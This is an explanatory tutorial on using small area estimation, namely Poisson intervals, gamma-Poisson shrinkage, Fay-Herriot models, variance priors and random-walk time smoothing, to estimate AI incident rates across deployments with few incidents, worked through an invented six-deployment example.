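# Pooling sparse AI incident counts across deployments and time with small area estimation

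## Why rates based on a few incidents mislead

Small area estimation is a branch of statistics for estimating rates and averages in places or groups with little data. Demographers and government statisticians developed its methods to produce figures for counties, towns and school districts from surveys designed to describe a whole state or country. The methods combine each place's own data with data from other places, and the combined estimates usually vary less than estimates from the local data alone. Organisations that track harm from artificial intelligence (AI) also have little data, because serious failures are rare and many products are new or small. They may have to estimate a rate from only one or two events.

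A developer that runs several AI products may need to know which has the worst incident rate, for instance to decide where its safety staff should look first. An *incident* here is one harmful or unwanted event in the use of an AI system, under a stated definition. A *deployment* is one AI product running one model version for one user population, so a chatbot offered to both adults and schoolchildren counts as two deployments. A *cell* is one deployment in one period, such as a month, and is the smallest unit for which the developer wants a rate. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which incidents could occur, measured in conversations, turns or miles. The *rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. A rate computed from a cell's own data alone is a *direct estimate*, or raw rate; *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) defines the term the same way for a region in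 one period.

The unit of exposure has to stay fixed because the rate depends on it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. Outsiders often cannot obtain any exposure figure, and *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) finds this gap nearly everywhere except in self-driving cars. The developer in the example below knows its own traffic.

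### Six deployments and their raw rates

The numbers in this table are invented. Exposure is in units of 100,000 conversations, so the consumer chat product had five million conversations in the period and the new agent had 5,000. The last column shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count.

| Deployment | Exposure | Incidents | Raw rate per 100,000 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
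| A. Consumer chat | 50 | 200 | 4 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| B. Coding assistant | 10 | 20 | 2 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| C. Tutoring | 2 | 14 | 7 | 3.8 to 11.7 |
| D. Companion app for teenagers | 0.2 | 3 | 15 | 3.1 to 43.8 |
| E. Medical pilot | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 18.4 |
| F. New agent | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |

By raw rate, the new agent is the worst product, the companion app is second worst, and the medical pilot is the safest. These are also the three smallest cells, each with 20,000 conversations or fewer. The new agent ranks worst because of a single incident. Without it, the agent's raw rate would have been zero, and it would have tied for best. With 5,000 conversations, its raw rate can only be 0, 20, 40 and so on.

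### How much a small count varies

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. It applies when incidents occur independently of one another at a constant underlying rate. If μ is the expected count, meaning the true rate multiplied by the exposure, then the probability of observing exactly y incidents is

P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

In this distribution the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation of the count is √μ. Estimating μ by the observed count y gives a standard error of about √y and a relative error of about 1/√y. Dividing by a known exposure to get a rate leaves the relative error unchanged, because it scales the estimate and its standard error equally. The relative error is 7% for the consumer chat product, 22% for the coding assistant, 27% for tutoring, 58% for the companion app and 100% for the new agent. It is undefined for the medical pilot,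 because the formula would divide by zero.

Relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of incidents, so a precise rate requires many of them. A relative error of 10% requires 100 incidents, which at a rate of 4 per 100,000 means 2.5 million conversations. The medical pilot, at 20,000 conversations a period, would need 125 periods to have that many.

An incident rate is subject to error even when the developer has logs of every conversation rather than a sample. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, treat even a complete count of deaths as one of many results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. A developer who wants to know how safe a product is, and how it will do next month, needs to know about those circumstances, and the count is only indirect evidence of them.

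The independence assumption may not hold. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2015), a set of epidemiology course notes, suggests that the Poisson model may fit the yearly number of plane crashes better than the number of people killed in them. One crash can kill many people at once, just as one faulty software update could produce fifty AI incidents in an afternoon. When counts vary more than they would if events were independent and occurred at a constant rate, they show *overdispersion*, and 1/√y understates the error.

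Even without this complication, small cells tend to fall at both ends of a ranking. Suppose all six deployments had the same true rate of 4 per 100,000. Under the Poisson formula, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the three smallest cells would have a raw rate of 10 or more per 100,000. At least one of them would have a rate of zero in about 19 periods out of 20. The consumer chat product, with 200 expected incidents, would almost never have a rate that high or that low.

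*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes this pattern in kidney cancer rates across US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest both have small populations. Rates in small counties range from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the largest counties all have rates of about 5. Both the lowest-rate and highest-rate counties are mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates might attribute them to clean air and fresh food.

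Wainer also examined test scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as expected if size did not matter, but so were nine of the 50 worst. Someone who looked only at the best schools might conclude that small schools teach better, and American foundations did spend heavily on breaking up large ones.

Rates based on small numbers also attract headlines. The McGill notes reprint a 1989 newspaper report that children near a Canadian nuclear plant had 3.5 times the normal rate of leukaemia. According to the notes, the published interval of 0.4 to 12.6 times normal implies that the ratio came from two cases where 0.57 were expected. A much more precise ratio of 1.4, based on 18 cases at another plant, appeared in the report's last paragraph.

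Misleading rates harm decisions as well as public understanding. Riggan, Manton and colleagues (1991) warned that when local disease rates are used to choose sites for environmental clean-up, random error in those rates systematically steers action toward the smallest populations, where chance extremes are most common. Similarly, a developer that sent its reviewers each month to the product with the highest raw rate would often send them to a small product that had just been unlucky.

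### Intervals for three incidents and for none

An interval shows the uncertainty, but the usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small counts. For the companion app's three incidents, it gives a rate between −2 and 32 per 100,000, and a negative rate is impossible. The exact method instead uses the Poisson formula to find lower and upper limits for the expected count. The lower limit is 0.62, the expected count at which three or more incidents would have a 2.5% probability. The upper limit is 8.77, the expected count at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% probability. Dividing both by the exposure of 0.2 gives roughly 3 to 44 per 100,000. The companion app could therefore be anywhere from slightly safer than consumer chat to ten times as dangerous.

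When no events have occurred in n cases, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% limit for the risk at 3/n, provided n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The 3 comes from the Poisson probability of no events, e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when the expected count μ is almost exactly 3. For the medical pilot, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/0.2, or 15 per 100,000. (The table has 18.4 because its two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.) The pilot's record of no incidents is therefore compatible with a rate nearly four times that of consumer chat.

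Real reports of zero incidents need the same treatment. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim from a company earnings call. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be almost 8 notable incidents per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, a fleet would complete 380,000 miles without a crash about one time in five. The comparison is rough because "notable incident" and "crash" may cover different events, but 380,000 miles is too few to show that Tesla's cars crash less often than human drivers.

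Tests before release have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of language models adapted to particular tasks, reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 150 failures per 100,000 runs, ten times the upper limit for the medical pilot. A failure with a rate of 1 per 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in 2,000 runs, but it would occur about 50 times in the consumer chat product's five million conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that events never observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

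### Separate rates or one common rate

The simplest policy is to estimate each deployment's rate separately. This preserves real differences between products and is sufficient for the consumer chat product, but the estimates are close to useless for the small cells. Statistical agencies often withhold such figures. The US National Center for Health Statistics, as Kochanek and colleagues explain, now prints an asterisk instead of a death rate based on fewer than 10 deaths; until the 2023 data, the threshold was 20. Applying the current rule to the six deployments would remove the rates for the companion app, the medical pilot and the new agent. This would avoid publishing misleading rates, but it would leave the people responsible for teenagers and patients without an estimate.

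The opposite policy assumes that every deployment has the same rate. The six together had 238 incidents over 62.45 units of exposure, or 3.8 per 100,000, with a relative error of only 6%. But consumer chat supplies 84% of the incidents, so the common rate is largely the consumer chat rate. It is also demonstrably wrong for the coding assistant. At that rate, the coding assistant should have had about 38 incidents, and the chance of 20 or fewer is roughly one in a thousand. Tutoring looks worse than average, with 14 incidents where the common rate predicts between seven and eight. Assigning 3.8 to the medical pilot would mean guessing that patients and clinicians meet the same hazards as people chatting at home.

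*Partial pooling* is a compromise between these policies. It estimates each cell from its own data and from other cells, giving the cell's own data more weight when there is more of it. The consumer chat estimate would hardly change, while the new agent's estimate would move a long way toward the group average. Statisticians call this movement *shrinkage*.

### Where small area estimation came from

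Statisticians faced this problem in surveys long before anyone counted AI incidents. Datta and Ghosh (2012) explain in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* that a survey large enough to measure income in a state usually has too few respondents in any one county, and money for a bigger survey is rarely available. Even so, in the early 1990s the US Congress required poverty estimates for counties and school districts at least every two years. Statisticians dealt with the shortage of data by "borrowing strength", or using data from similar areas to raise the effective sample size of each one. Early versions pulled a county's average toward the state average. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, when estimating three or more means at once, pulling the estimates toward a common value can give a smaller total squared error than leaving them alone. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot applied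 the idea to small areas in 1979, in a model of income in small places that is still the basic one, according to Rao and Rao (2026) in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*. An area counts as small when its sample is too small for a reliable direct estimate, whatever its geographic size. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational assessments, also includes population subgroups in its definition.

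Many of these methods are Bayesian, which means they describe what is known about a rate with a probability distribution. The *prior* is the distribution before the cell's data come in. Reweighting each possible rate by how probable it makes the data gives the *posterior*.

For simplicity, suppose the medical pilot's true rate is either 4 or 15 per 100,000, and the prior gives each a probability of 50%. The chance of seeing zero incidents is 45% if the rate is 4 and 5% if it is 15. After zero incidents, the posterior probability of the lower rate is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. With the same prior, the new agent's one incident raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 68%, even though the agent's raw rate of 20 is above both possible rates. In practice, the prior covers a continuous range of rates, and the *posterior interval* is the range that contains a stated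 share of the posterior probability, commonly 95%.

The choice of prior matters most when data are sparse. With the same evidence, lowering the prior probability of the higher rate from 50% to 10% would lower the new agent's posterior probability from 68% to 19%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have occurred. It also warns against the seemingly cautious habit of using the upper 95% limit as the estimate in later calculations. For the medical pilot, that would mean planning for 15 incidents per 100,000 conversations after observing none. The paper recommends a prior that uses all the available information, which for a developer with six deployments includes information from the other five.

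## How shrinkage steadies a noisy rate

A developer with records from six deployments can use them to build the prior for each one. The simplest way is to assume that the six true rates come from a single distribution. Estimates for small cells then move toward the average of this distribution, and its variance, called the *between-group variance*, determines how far. They move further when true rates barely differ between deployments, because a raw rate far from the average is then probably noise. They move less when true rates differ widely, since such a raw rate may well be real.

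Using one distribution for all six deployments treats them as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data we have no reason to expect a higher rate in one than in another. That assumption is doubtful for a coding assistant and a companion app for teenagers, but it keeps the arithmetic short enough to check by hand.

### The gamma-Poisson model

Let λ be a deployment's true rate, E its exposure and y its number of incidents. The count follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ. A common prior for λ is the gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates and has two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b².

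y ~ Poisson(Eλ)

λ ~ Gamma(a, b)

The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data. Leaving out factors that do not involve λ, the steps are:

prior: λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

probability of y incidents: λ^y × e^(−Eλ)

product: λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ)

The product has the same form as the prior, with a + y in place of a and b + E in place of b. The posterior is therefore Gamma(a + y, b + E), and its mean is

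(a + y) / (b + E)

Quick, Song and Tabb (2020), in *Evaluating the Informativeness of the Besag-York-Mollié CAR Model*, interpret a as a "prior number of events" and b as a "prior sample size". In effect, the developer adds a imaginary incidents and b units of imaginary exposure to each deployment's record, then computes an ordinary rate. The same formula can be rearranged as a weighted average:

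posterior mean = E/(E + b) × raw rate + b/(E + b) × group mean

Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) point out in *Rgbp*, a paper on software for such models, that an estimate moves more than halfway to the group mean whenever the prior's exposure exceeds the cell's.

The table below uses a = 2 and b = 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic. These values amount to two imaginary incidents in 50,000 conversations. The group mean is then 4 per 100,000, and 95% of true rates lie between about 0.5 and 11 per 100,000.

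| Deployment | Raw rate | Weight on raw rate | Pooled rate | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Consumer chat | 4 | 99% | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| B. Coding assistant | 2 | 95% | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| C. Tutoring | 7 | 80% | 6.4 | 3.7 to 9.9 |
| D. Companion app for teenagers | 15 | 29% | 7.1 | 2.3 to 14.6 |
| E. Medical pilot | 0 | 29% | 2.9 | 0.3 to 8.0 |
| F. New agent | 20 | 9% | 5.5 | 1.1 to 13.1 |

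The companion app had three incidents in 20,000 conversations. Adding the prior's two incidents in 50,000 gives five in 70,000, or 7.1 per 100,000. The weighted average gives the same rate. The raw rate of 15 has a weight of 0.2/0.7, or 2/7, and contributes 4.3. The group mean of 4 has a weight of 5/7 and contributes 2.9. The two contributions sum to 7.1 before rounding.

The new agent had one incident in 5,000 conversations, a raw rate of 20 per 100,000. Adding the prior's two incidents in 50,000 conversations gives three in 55,000, or a pooled rate of 5.5 per 100,000. The raw rate has a weight of only 1/11 and contributes 1.8, while the group mean of 4 contributes 3.6. A second incident would have doubled the agent's raw rate to 40 but raised its pooled rate only to 7.3.

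Pooling changes the ranking at both ends. The new agent moves from worst to third worst, after the companion app and tutoring. The coding assistant replaces the medical pilot as the safest product, because 20 incidents in a million conversations are better evidence of a low rate than no incidents in 20,000.

Shrinkage also narrows the intervals. The companion app's exact interval ran from 3 to 44, and its posterior interval runs from 2 to 15, which is still wide. In disease mapping, *Restricted Multivariate Spatial Modeling* (Kwon and Quick, 2026) calls a rate reliable when its posterior median is larger than the width of its 95% interval. In the gamma-Poisson model, this requires y + a, the observed incidents plus those from the prior, to be at least 16. *Reliable event rates for disease mapping* (2023) gives lower thresholds of about 11 events at the 90% level and seven at the 80% level.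 Tutoring, with 14 incidents and two from the prior, just qualifies at 95%. The companion app has five in total and misses even the 80% threshold.

Kwon and Quick warn that a strong prior can make an estimate pass this test even when a deployment has no incidents. With a = 16 and b = 4, the group mean is still 4, but the medical pilot's estimate becomes 3.8 with an interval of 2.2 to 5.9. That estimate would count as reliable even though almost all the information behind it came from the prior.

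### The Fay-Herriot model

The model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 applies the same idea to survey estimates, using normal distributions. It has two levels, which Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data*, call the sampling model and the linking model. For area i, with direct estimate d and true value θ, they are

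sampling model: d_i ~ Normal(θ_i, V_i)

linking model: θ_i = x_iβ + u_i, with u_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

V_i is the sampling variance, the square of the direct estimate's standard error. The term x_iβ is a regression prediction from known features of the area, such as population density. The *random effect* u_i is the area's departure from that prediction, and σ² is the between-group variance. When β and σ² are known, the estimate for an area is

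σ²/(σ² + V_i) × direct estimate + V_i/(σ² + V_i) × regression prediction

A noisy direct estimate has a large V_i, so it gets a small weight. The gamma-Poisson weight follows the same rule. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the between-group variance is 2/0.25, or 8. At the group mean of 4, the companion app's raw rate has a sampling variance of 4/0.2, or 20. Its weight is therefore 8/(8 + 20), the same 29% as before.

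The regression lets each area's estimate move toward a prediction based on that area's features. If past data suggested a rate of 8 for products used by minors, the companion app's prior could be a = 4 with b = 0.5, and its pooled rate would be 10 instead of 7.1. But useful predictors can be hard to find. Dong and colleagues tried population, night-time lights, vegetation and travel time to a health facility as predictors of antenatal care in Kenya, and their estimates for 300 small areas hardly changed.

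Fay and Herriot's model has the same form as a standard teaching example about coaching for a school test, according to *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024). The paper also identifies a weakness in the model, which treats V_i as known when in practice it is an often noisy estimate. Statisticians therefore usually smooth the variances before fitting the model.

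### Survey weights

Many direct estimates come from samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others. A *survey weight* corrects for this. It is one divided by a person's probability of selection, so someone with a 1% chance of selection represents 100 people. The weighted estimate of the proportion of people with a condition is the sum of the weights of sampled people who have it, divided by the sum of all the weights in the sample.

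Suppose a developer has no incident log for a product with 20,000 conversations and relies on human reviewers. An automatic filter flags 200 conversations, and the reviewers read all of them plus 198 of the other 19,800. They find 10 incidents, all in flagged conversations. Dividing 10 by the 398 conversations they read gives about 2,500 incidents per 100,000. This is about 50 times too high because the reviewers read a much larger share of the flagged conversations, where incidents were more likely. Weighting corrects for this by counting each flagged conversation once and each unflagged conversation they read 100 times, which gives 10/20,000, or 50 per 100,000. But weighting also makes the estimate less precise, since a single incident among the unflagged conversations they read would have raised it from 50 to 550.

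Health surveys have milder versions of this problem. *Small Area Estimation Methods for Multivariate Health and Demographic Outcomes* (Schumacher and Wakefield, 2025) compares weighted and unweighted averages from a 2014 survey in Kenya. On a standardised scale of children's weight for age, the average was −0.89 without weights and −0.78 with them. The gap is 12 times the standard error of the unweighted average, which did not reflect this bias. The standard error that accounts for the survey's design was almost twice as large.

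In a Fay-Herriot model, the survey weights enter through the direct estimate and its variance, V_i, so the second level can combine areas without separately describing how the survey chose its respondents. As a safeguard, the pooled estimate approaches the weighted direct estimate as an area's sample grows and V_i falls toward zero. The counts for the six deployments need no weights because they cover every conversation.

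### Summaries or individual records

The Fay-Herriot model is an *area-level* model, which uses one summary per area as its data. A *unit-level* model uses individual records, or small clusters of them. Battese, Harter and Fuller published one of the first in 1988. They modeled each record's value as the sum of a regression prediction, an effect shared by all records in the same area, and an error specific to that record. A unit-level model for AI incidents could use the length or topic of each conversation, details that would be lost in an average for the whole deployment.

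The extra detail requires more assumptions. Dong and colleagues consider the main limitation of their cluster-level models to be a hard-to-check assumption about how individual outcomes arise. Such models must also explicitly represent the survey's design. The 2022 Kenyan survey over-represented urban areas, where antenatal care was more common, so a model that ignored the urban-rural difference overestimated the use of care. An analyst who models the difference must then combine the urban and rural predictions in the right proportions, which may require outside data.

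Schumacher and Wakefield summarise earlier advice that direct estimates are best where the sample is large enough, area-level models can reduce the variance when direct estimates are usable but imprecise, and unit-level models become necessary when direct estimates are unreliable. The distinction between area-level and unit-level models matters less for the six deployments. If every conversation in a deployment has the same incident rate, the individual records add no information about that rate beyond the total count and the exposure.

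### Cells full of zeros

The normal model fails when a cell has no incidents. The usual estimate of a raw rate's sampling variance is y/E², which is zero for the medical pilot. A Fay-Herriot model with that variance would put all the weight on the raw rate and give an estimate of zero with no uncertainty. Taking logarithms first, as Fay and Herriot did for incomes, does not help because zero has no logarithm.

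Small non-zero counts also cause trouble. The companion app's estimated variance is 3/0.04, or 75, well above the 20 expected at the group mean. Using that estimate would cut the app's weight from 29% to 10% and its estimated rate from 7.1 to 5.1. When variances are estimated this way, a cell whose rate is high by chance looks noisier than it is, so its rate shrinks too much. Rates that are low by chance look too precise and shrink too little.

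*Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (Wakefield, Jiang and Wu, 2026) addresses the problem in a survey of wasting, or low weight for height, among children in Zambia. Of 115 districts, three had no data, and the variance formula gave no usable variance in another 24. Ten of these 24 had only one sampled cluster of households, and the other 14 had several clusters with identical rates. The paper adds a "phantom" cluster with the national urban or rural rate and an average weight. This resembles the imaginary incidents and exposure of the gamma prior, but its purpose is to produce a usable variance for the Fay-Herriot model.

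Phantom data can repair only a minority of cells. When many direct estimates are 0% or 100%, *Space-Time Smoothing of Demographic and Health Indicators using the R Package SUMMER* (Li, Martin and colleagues, 2020) recommends modelling the counts themselves. It uses a beta-binomial model, which suits proportions and allows for overdispersion (more variation than a binomial model predicts). AI incident data will often need a count model from the start, because a small deployment can easily go a month without an incident.

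The simple gamma-Poisson model handles zeros, but it does not allow for overdispersion within a cell. When a single cause produces a burst of incidents, the model treats them as independent evidence and gives the raw rate too much weight.

### Estimating the between-group variance

So far a and b have been given, but in practice the developer has to estimate them. Raw rates vary both because true rates differ and because small counts are noisy. The basic approach is to subtract the expected noise variance from the observed variance, which leaves an estimate of the between-group variance.

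The six raw rates have a variance of 62. At a true rate of 4, their sampling variances average about 20, and subtracting this leaves 42 as the estimated variance between the true rates. This estimate depends heavily on the new agent's single incident. Without that incident, the observed variance would be 33 and the estimate would fall to 12. In other data sets the subtraction can give a negative number, which analysts replace with zero, and every deployment then receives the same estimated rate.

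A better method gives less influence to noisy cells. It calculates the joint probability of all six counts under each possible value of a, with the group mean held at 4. This probability is highest when a is about 5.5, but any value from roughly 0.6 to 60 is compatible with the counts by the usual 95% criterion, so the strength of the prior is uncertain by a factor of about 100. The next table shows how this uncertainty affects the pooled rates.

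| Prior incidents (a) | B. Coding | C. Tutoring | D. Companion | E. Medical | F. New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The consumer chat estimate stays at 4.0 throughout. The companion app ranks worst when a is 2, but tutoring ranks worst when a is 5.5. A developer who published the ranking from only one value of a would be hiding a choice that the data cannot determine.

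Six deployments give only six observations of how deployments differ, and the three smallest are so noisy that they add little. More conversations on consumer chat would not help, because its rate is already precise. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) uses the test-coaching example to show the effect of having few groups. Under a flat prior, data from eight schools gave a plausible range for the between-school standard deviation, but with only three of the schools, the range extended to unrealistically high values, which would have produced too little shrinkage. Gelman also noted that the data can never rule out a between-group variance of zero.

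A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the between-group variance and averages the pooled rates over the variance's plausible values, so the intervals for the rates include uncertainty about the variance. Another method needs less computation because it uses only the single best estimate of the variance. Gelman and colleagues (2011) proposed adding a weak prior to this method to keep the estimate above zero.

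### Priors on the variance

With so few groups, the prior on the variance has a large influence. Count models often describe differences between groups with a normal distribution on the logarithm of the rate, with standard deviation σ. Quick and colleagues approximate the gamma prior's number of incidents as a = 1/(e^(σ²) − 1), so the example's a = 2 corresponds to σ = 0.64.

For many years, analysts usually put an *inverse-gamma* prior on σ², which made computation easy. They often set its two parameters to tiny values such as 0.001, hoping to make it neutral. Gelman found that this prior has a sharp peak near zero and that the results are sensitive to the value chosen. Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, object that the usual priors of this family have zero density at σ = 0, which excludes the simple model with no differences between groups. The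 two criticisms are compatible because, with both parameters at 0.001, the density for σ is zero at exactly 0 but peaks at about 0.04, where pooling is almost complete.

A prior that looks vague can still pool estimates strongly. Quick and colleagues fitted a standard model with inverse-gamma priors to heart disease deaths in Oklahoma. The model, which shares information between neighbouring counties, added as much information as about 23 extra deaths per county, although 64 of the 77 counties had recorded fewer than 10. Across other states, its contribution ranged from under 5.5 deaths per county in Virginia to over 36 in Ohio.

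Simpson and colleagues proposed *penalised complexity priors* instead. For a normal random effect, the prior is an exponential distribution on σ, with a density that is highest at zero and falls steadily. The user chooses a value U that σ is unlikely to exceed and a small probability α that it does. The exponential's rate is −ln(α)/U. Li and colleagues' software defaults to a 1% chance that σ exceeds 1, which gives a rate of 4.6.

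This default is stronger than it may sound. Its median for σ is 0.15, which is equivalent to about 44 prior incidents by the conversion above. At that strength, the companion app's rate would be 4.2. Raising U to 3 triples the median to 0.45, which is equivalent to between four and five incidents. Simpson and colleagues found a similar risk in a test problem with seven unknown means. When the true effects were large, U = 1 gave a larger error than no shrinkage at all, while U = 5 performed about as well as a half-Cauchy prior, which has a heavier tail.

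Experts still disagree about which prior to use by default. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) compared the inverse-gamma with the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy. In most of its simulations the half-t gave less biased estimates of σ, but the inverse-gamma generally gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often. By 2018 Gelman favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 (*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*), although Simpson and colleagues had reported that priors with normal tails performed badly when the true model was moderately complex.

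On the log scale, the median of Gelman's half-normal prior is 0.67, which is equivalent to fewer than two prior incidents, compared with 44 for the software default. The companion app's estimated rate would be 7.5 with the half-normal and 4.2 with the default. With six deployments, a developer should report results under several priors and choose U based on what is known about how much products differ.

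### Lower average error and biased cells

Shrinkage adds bias to reduce variance. The companion app's raw rate is right on average over repeated periods but varies a lot. Its pooled rate varies much less but is too close to 4 on average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, reflects both bias and variance.

If deployments' true rates follow the assumed distribution, pooling cuts the mean squared error for a deployment of the companion app's size from 20 to 5.7. The effect on a single deployment depends on its true rate. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the pooled estimate has the lower error if the companion app's true rate is between 1 and 16 per 100,000, and the raw rate has the lower error outside that range.

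The exceptions include the deployments a safety team most needs to find. If the companion app's true rate were 20, its pooled rate would average only 8.6, and the mean squared error would rise from 100 to 139. Its 95% posterior interval would contain the true rate only about one time in five. Under the assumed prior, such a rate would occur in about one deployment in 2,000, so the stated 95% coverage depends on whether the companion app belongs with the other five. Dong and colleagues describe the same limitation for maps of health indicators, where coverage is close to the stated level across the map but an interval for one area is harder to interpret.

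## How neighbouring regions and years share information

Health statisticians usually know that neighbouring regions and consecutive years tend to have similar disease rates. Pulling every estimate toward one average leaves this knowledge unused, so their standard models also pull each estimate toward those for neighbouring regions and adjacent years. A developer with several periods of incident logs could apply the same method directly to adjacent periods. Applying it across regions requires a list of neighbours, which counties have and AI products do not.

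### The model one term at a time

Let y be the number of events in region i and period t, and E the exposure. The full model is

y_it ~ Poisson(E_it × rate_it)

log(rate_it) = μ + x_itβ + α_t + ε_t + S_i + e_i + δ_it

SUMMER, the health survey software by Li and colleagues, uses the same terms but replaces the log with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because it models proportions. For rare events the two scales are nearly identical. Each term added on the log scale acts as a multiplier on the rate. The values below, for one region in one year, are invented.

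| Term | What it represents | Multiplier | Rate per 100,000 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall level | – | 4.0 |
| x_itβ | Covariates, such as an older population | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| α_t | Smooth time trend shared by all regions | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| ε_t | Independent shock to all regions in this year | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| S_i | Smooth spatial effect, similar in nearby regions | 1.25 | 8.1 |
| e_i | Independent effect of this region | 0.8 | 6.5 |
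| δ_it | Interaction: this region's departure from the shared trend this year | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Every term from α_t down has a normal prior centred on zero, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1. Each term has its own variance or a share of one. If the data don't support including a term, its estimated variance falls toward zero and its multiplier toward 1.

Covariates can improve predictions, and they can also help separate effects that are mixed together in the data. *Space-Time Smoothing Models for Sub-National Measles Routine Immunization Coverage Estimation* (Dong and Wakefield, 2020) estimates how many Nigerian children received a measles vaccine at routine appointments. Survey answers rarely show whether a dose came from an appointment or a mass campaign, so the model includes a covariate that equals 1 for groups of children who had also been through a campaign and 0 for the rest. Setting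 it to 0 for everyone gives an estimate of routine coverage alone. The model also includes an independent effect for each survey, which accounts for differences between surveys but cannot correct a bias they all share. A developer who replaced an incident detector halfway through the year could handle the change in a similar way.

The two time terms separate lasting changes from temporary ones. If the model had only the smooth trend, a one-year spike would either disappear from the estimates or distort those for the years around it. The independent shock accounts for the spike separately. Li and colleagues let the analyst decide whether to include the shock in the estimates. Including it makes sense if it reflects a real event, such as an epidemic, but not if it reflects a fault in that year's data collection.

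### Random walks through time

The simplest prior for a smooth trend is the *first-order random walk*, or RW1. Each period's value equals the previous one plus a random step:

α_t = α_(t−1) + step, with step ~ Normal(0, s)

The step variance s controls the smoothness. A period in the middle of the series takes part in two steps, one into it and one out of it. Its prior density, given the periods on either side, is therefore proportional to

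e^(−(α_t − α_(t−1))²/2s) × e^(−(α_(t+1) − α_t)²/2s)

Multiplying out the squares shows that this is a normal distribution whose mean is the average of the two neighbouring values and whose variance is s/2.

The companion app for teenagers had three incidents and a raw rate of 15 per 100,000. Suppose that its period was one year and that its rate was known to be 6 in both the year before and the year after. The log of 15 is 2.71 and the log of 6 is 1.79. On the log scale, the sampling variance of a rate is about one divided by the count, or 1/3 here. The Fay-Herriot formula then gives the weight on the raw value:

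weight = (s/2) / (s/2 + 1/3)

With s = 0.1, the weight is 0.05/0.383, or 13%. The log-scale estimate is 1.79 + 0.13 × 0.92 = 1.91, which corresponds to a rate of 6.8.

| Step variance | One-standard-deviation rise in a year | Weight on raw rate | Estimated rate | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 13% | 6.8 | 4.5 to 10.2 |
| 1 | 172% | 60% | 10.4 | 4.3 to 25 |

A jump from 6 to 15 and back is probably noise if rates normally change by about a third in a year, but much of it could be real if rates often almost triple. The analyst usually estimates s, which measures the typical size of these changes, from the data, but three years of data contain only two year-to-year changes.

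Approximating the variance as 1/3 introduces a small error. A count that is high by chance appears more precise than it is on the log scale, so the estimate moves too little. Using the Poisson probabilities directly gives most probable log rates that correspond to 6.5 and 9.9 instead of 6.8 and 10.4. The example also treats the neighbouring rates as known. A real model estimates all the years together, so the middle year's three incidents would slightly raise the estimates for the years on either side.

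The most recent period has only one neighbour, so its prior variance is s instead of s/2. If the three incidents had occurred in the latest year, the estimates would be 7.4 and 11.9. The rest of the series therefore does least to stabilise the estimate for the latest period, which is the one a safety team monitoring incidents most wants to know about.

A *second-order random walk*, or RW2, applies the same idea to changes in the trend:

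α_t = 2α_(t−1) − α_(t−2) + step

*Bayesian copula-based modelling for multi-type spatio-temporal epidemic data* (2026) uses this prior for the background trend of an epidemic. According to *Smoothing for age-period-cohort models* (2023), RW1 penalises departures from a constant, while RW2 penalises departures from a straight line. A straight line on the log scale means growth or decline by the same percentage each period.

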